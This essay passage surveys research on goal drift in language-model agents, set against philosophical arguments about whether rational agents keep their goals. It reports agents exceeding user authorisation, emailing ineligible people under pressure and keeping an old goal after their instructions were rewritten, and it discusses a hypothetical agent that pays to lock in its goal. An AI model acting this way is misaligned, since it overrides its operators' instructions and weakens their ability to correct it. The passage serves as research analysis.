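Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of the means you will need later, as Marian would if she poured away tomorrow's paint. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Without paint, Marian would fail at something she is still trying to do, whereas if she no longer had the goal, the unpainted wall would not be a failure to achieve any goal of hers.

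The exception is hard to justify, because irrationality and failure can each occur without the other. If Marian pours away her paint and a neighbour happens to finish the wall, she gets what she wanted, but pouring the paint away was still irrational. If lightning destroys the wall overnight, she doesn't get what she wanted, though she did nothing irrational. Whether she was rational depends on whether she took the means she believed necessary when she made her choice, not on whether she later failed at a goal she still had.

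An exact statement of the rule helps to show where the two sides part. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* quotes a version by Broome, which applies to a person at a single time. It requires that the person intend a means if three things are true of them at that time:

- They intend some end.
- They believe that without the means, the end would not come about.
- They believe that the means would not come about unless they themselves intended it then.

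On the first day, Marian intends the wall to be blue. She believes that it won't be unless she keeps her goal, and that she won't keep her goal unless she intends to. The rule therefore requires her to intend to keep it, which means pressing the button. Every part of the rule concerns the first day, so her loss of interest on the second day can't excuse her. The rule also makes no exception for means that are themselves goals.

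But Marian can satisfy the rule either by intending to press the button or by no longer intending that the wall be blue. If she drops the goal completely on the first day, before deciding about the button, pressing it would serve none of her ends, so she breaks no requirement. Southan and colleagues are right about this case. The rule lets her change her mind, but it forbids wanting a blue wall while knowingly letting that want lapse.

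Expected utility theory is stricter if the agent can choose whether to drop its goal. In period 3, the loyalist can pay for the lock and expect 7 clips, or do nothing and expect 3. Its present goal ranks the first option higher, so declining the lock is a mistake in period 3, whatever the agent wants in period 6. Declining would not be a mistake for the adapter, which doesn't use its present goal to evaluate later periods. The theory also doesn't cover cases where the goal fades without the agent having a choice.

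Southan and colleagues therefore have a point against anyone who thinks that rational agents must preserve their goals, whatever their wants are like. Some wants are for a result whether or not the person will still want it when it arrives, while others matter only as long as the person has them. In another of their examples, Ronya aims to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her, but she abandons this goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. If she wanted cake only because she had a taste for it, declining it after the taste has gone is no loss by any standard she ever had. Declining would be a loss by one of her own standards if she had promised her grandmother never to refuse cake.

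Hunger is usually a want of the second kind. Someone who wants dinner only because they are hungry could take a safe pill that removed the hunger and be just as content. A parent who wants their child to be well would refuse a pill that made them stop caring, even if it left them equally content, because the child would be worse off. An AI whose wants were all like hunger would have no reason to buy the lock. But if the pill were cheaper than the ingredients, the AI might always take the pill instead of cooking.

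## A language model that drifts from its instructions

A language-model agent may start a long task by maximising profits, as instructed, and later give up profits to cut emissions. Researchers call this goal drift, although the model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while it works. With fixed weights, the model follows a single policy throughout, in the sense that Everitt and colleagues used. This policy is a rule that takes the text so far, including the model's instructions, its own output and the results of its actions, and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text.

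Whether the model's goal has changed depends on what "goal" means. If the goal is the instruction, it changes only when the text does. An agent that buys green shares with "maximise profits" still at the top of its context has the same goal but is failing to pursue it. However, some runs become too long for the context window, and the program around the model then replaces the early text with a summary. If the summary omits the instruction, the agent no longer has the goal in this sense.

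If the model's goal is a disposition in its weights, such as a tendency to please whoever wrote last, the goal cannot change during a run. A longer history only brings out behaviour that was already part of that disposition.

A goal can also be just a summary of behaviour, as it is in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating a complex system as a rational agent with desires can give useful predictions. For example, "it maximises profits" might best predict an agent's first ten purchases, and "it minimises emissions" might best predict the next twenty. The agent's goal would then have changed, even though its weights and instruction had not.

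### Profits against emissions

Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent a goal in its system prompt, which holds its standing instructions. The goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies the agent owned. Each available share served only one of these goals.

In one test, the agents traded for 30 quarters while receiving messages that nudged them towards the other aim, including news of successful rivals, emails from unhappy investors and staff, and distracting technical questions. No message told an agent to change its goal, but an agent that began to drift received articles praising its new direction.

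The drift score compares the proportion of its budget that an agent puts into the right group of stocks with and without this pressure. If the proportion falls from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored from 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored from 0.25 to 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable of the four models, drifted furthest from the goal of maximising profits.

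A stronger prompt nearly eliminated the drift. It described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other aim. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted a loose instruction, just as a human manager told to maximise profits might give some weight to worried investors.

Drift returned when agents had to switch goals. In a second test, the prompt told them to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then pursue their real goal, minimising emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), though it sometimes failed to sell a few old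 ones.

A fixed rule with a tendency to copy can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent makes one purchase a quarter. Half the time it follows the current instruction, and half the time it copies a random past purchase. If its goal changes after eight quarters of buying for profit, its chance of a wrong purchase starts at 50 per cent and falls to about 35 per cent by the tenth purchase under the new goal. If the goal changes after 32 quarters, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent by the tenth purchase, because a longer record takes more new purchases to outweigh.

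Arike and colleagues tested whether the drift came from copying or from the length of the context alone. When they replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. They call this second result only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. It also shows a limit of the score, since an agent that only copied random strings and never traded would get the maximum drift score even if it had no preference for profit.

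### Has drift shrunk?

In the original test it has. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar simulation with a strengthened prompt. Every newer model they tried stayed near zero for 30 quarters, and only GPT-4o mini drifted. They then looked for conditions that would bring the drift back:

| Condition | Result for the newer models |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure | Almost no drift |
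| Taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted | Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further; GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after a planned change of goal, which followed 32 quarters of the temporary goal | Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in full within ten quarters |
| Continuing their own run after someone rewrote the system prompt to reverse the goal | Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal; the GPT and Gemini models switched |

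In the third condition, most models bought the right shares with new money but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. In the fourth, the models that kept to the old goal may have done so because 15 quarters of their own earlier trades outweighed one edited line. Their behavior resembles that of the loyalist, which bought a lock to protect its goal, but these models did nothing to prevent the change.

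How much drift a model inherits also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues had agents order a hospital queue by insurance status, under pressure to put the sickest patients first. Most models recovered after taking over from a drifting agent, perhaps because sorting a queue is less confusing than managing a portfolio.

Newer models are not steadier in every setting. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, assigned agents opposing views on a contested policy. In all five models they tested without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. When the agents could discuss the issue, those using gpt-4.1 stayed in separate camps, while those using the newer gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 abandoned theirs. The length of the run cannot explain the shift, but openness to argument might. Whether that openness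 is a fault depends on whether the user wanted a stubborn character or a reasonable one.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures whether agents exceed what a user has authorised, for example by using data they may not use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authorisation in 57 per cent of runs. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) describes a simulated financial firm in which a manager repeatedly pressed an agent to email more people. The agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when the prompt did not state who was eligible. When the prompt did state this, the agent still emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs according to the paper's table, or 2 according to its abstract. These figures are hard to compare with the trading scores, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no standard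 criterion for goal drift.

Some apparent drift happens because the agent has lost its instructions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found no violations when a summary of the earlier text kept the limits on what an agent could do, and violations in 87 per cent of cases when the summary left them out. Agents can also leave out instructions when they write their own summaries. In *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in a video game, Kimi-K3 correctly identified a goal on a rooftop, replaced it with a driving goal after its history was compressed, and later dropped the original goal from its own summary. GPT-6-Astra used its history well in the same tests, changing its manoeuvre because it recalled that an earlier approach had failed.

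An instruction can also lose influence while it is still in the text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points, weaken over many turns while requirements persist. The paper attributes this mainly to the growing amount of text that competes for the model's attention. But each time the model obeys a requirement, it also produces an example it can copy later, which doesn't happen when it obeys a prohibition. The experiment could not fully separate the two explanations.

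### Boredom or imitation?

A person who adds numbers for hours may get bored and careless. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a similar task. Each model had a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

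Boredom, the length of the text and imitation of earlier mistakes could all explain this decline. Sinha and colleagues separated some of these explanations by editing the record of the model's past answers. The largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained only correct answers, so neither 100 repetitions nor the length of the text was enough to cause the decline in these models. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as they added more wrong answers to the record. Smaller models got worse even with a correct record, which fits the known difficulty of long contexts but does not alone rule out something like fatigue.

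Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Training that rewards correct results may also have weakened their tendency to continue patterns in their input.

A simpler test, on speech models that listen and talk at the same time, supports the same conclusion. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the models' context. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models later said it. A preference for variety would have had the opposite effect. Imitation may also explain the runaway consumption in the earlier homeostatic tasks.

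Agents that use tools also often get stuck in loops. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as repeating a tool call and getting the same observation back. An agent with a bonus for surprise would have little reason to do this. Agents without a set task do not seem to look especially hard for new things either. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), such agents spent 27.3 per cent of 93,594 turns rereading files and only 7.9 per cent reading the main records for the first time. This is weak evidence about the agents' preferences, because rereading can be sensible if an agent needs to check something.

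Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes the behaviour that looks most like boredom. When a user repeatedly sent only "hi", the model's replies were confused for about seven turns, then turned to stories, facts or newsletters. These became more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often with prompts for the user to say something else, and the replies finally shrank to an emoji or a "hi". Anthropic did not compare this with an equally long series of varied but empty messages, so the cause could be the repetition or the lack of anything to do.

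The model may also have taken each new "hi" as a request for a different reply. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) asked seven models to choose between smaller immediate rewards and larger delayed ones. Adding a sentence about pressure raised their measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation. The same sentence had an effect 4.5 times as large when it came in a follow-up to the model's first answer. The paper attributes the larger effect to models treating a repeated question as a request to answer differently. A model could therefore vary its answers to please the user without preferring variety itself.

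In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, the economist Alex Imas and two colleagues asked agents to write a summary. Some summaries were accepted quickly, while other agents had to revise theirs five or six times without learning what was wrong. Over 3,680 sessions, the agents that had to revise repeatedly expressed slightly more doubt about the legitimacy of the system, a shift of about 2 to 5 per cent on a seven-point scale. The unexplained rejections, the repetition or both could have caused the difference. Imas and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been playing a frustrated worker.

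In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for later copies of themselves. Copies that read notes from the repetitive sessions showed a similar shift even when their own work was light. Their weights were unchanged, but the notes extended their preference memory beyond a single run.

### One objective or many?

Some writers conclude that language models have context-dependent utilities. They propose replacing U(x), which gives each outcome x a fixed value, with U(x, c), where c is the context. Such an agent might value profits in one context and low emissions in another, and pursue each competently.

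One argument for this view is that the reward used in training may not favor an agent with one lasting goal. Suppose training rewards an agent for going from A through B and C to D. The agent might want to reach D all along, or it might want B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. Both kinds of agent earn the full reward. If someone closed the road from B to C after training, an agent that had wanted D all along would look for another way there, while the other kind might keep trying to reach C.

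On the opposing view, one fixed objective describes the agent in every context, and the text changes only what the agent believes and can do. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives this view some support, because it found that three models were more likely to break an instruction that opposed values such as security and privacy than one that supported them. This suggests that the models' weights contain lasting priorities that did not come from a prompt. But the models also violated security under sustained pressure, so those priorities were not absolute.

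The two views can both be true, because the context is part of the history, so U(x, c) is itself a fixed utility function over histories. Their predictions differ only if the fixed objective is limited to something specific, such as profits.

Repeated runs can then help to distinguish them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which differs from run to run:

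error = bias² + variance

Suppose an agent should put none of its money into green shares. If it puts in 40 per cent every time, its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, all from bias. If it puts in 0 per cent in half its runs and 80 per cent in the other half, the average is the same but variance adds another 0.16. An agent with one wrong objective should show the same bias in every context. An agent with context-dependent utilities should be consistent within each context but differ between them. An agent with no stable goal should vary widely even across reruns of the same context.

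*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* gives some evidence that models behave consistently within a context. The three models that drifted most did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of reruns of tasks on which they drifted at least once. Menon and colleagues found that behaviour differed between contexts. The same model with the same instruction traded for profit when given its own record but drifted when given GPT-4o mini's. This is evidence against Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash having a fixed objective of maximising profits, but GPT-5.1's behaviour fits such an objective well.

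The drift could still come from a fixed objective of doing what the operator wants, because an agent might take past green purchases as a sign that the operator approves of them. Researchers could test this by telling the agent that a faulty program had made those purchases. If it went back to maximising profits, it had probably used the record as evidence. If it kept buying green shares, imitation or a context-dependent utility would be more likely. Researchers could distinguish between those two by replacing the shares it had been buying with unfamiliar ones. An agent that now valued low emissions should look for the greenest of the new shares, while one that was only copying would have no reason to.
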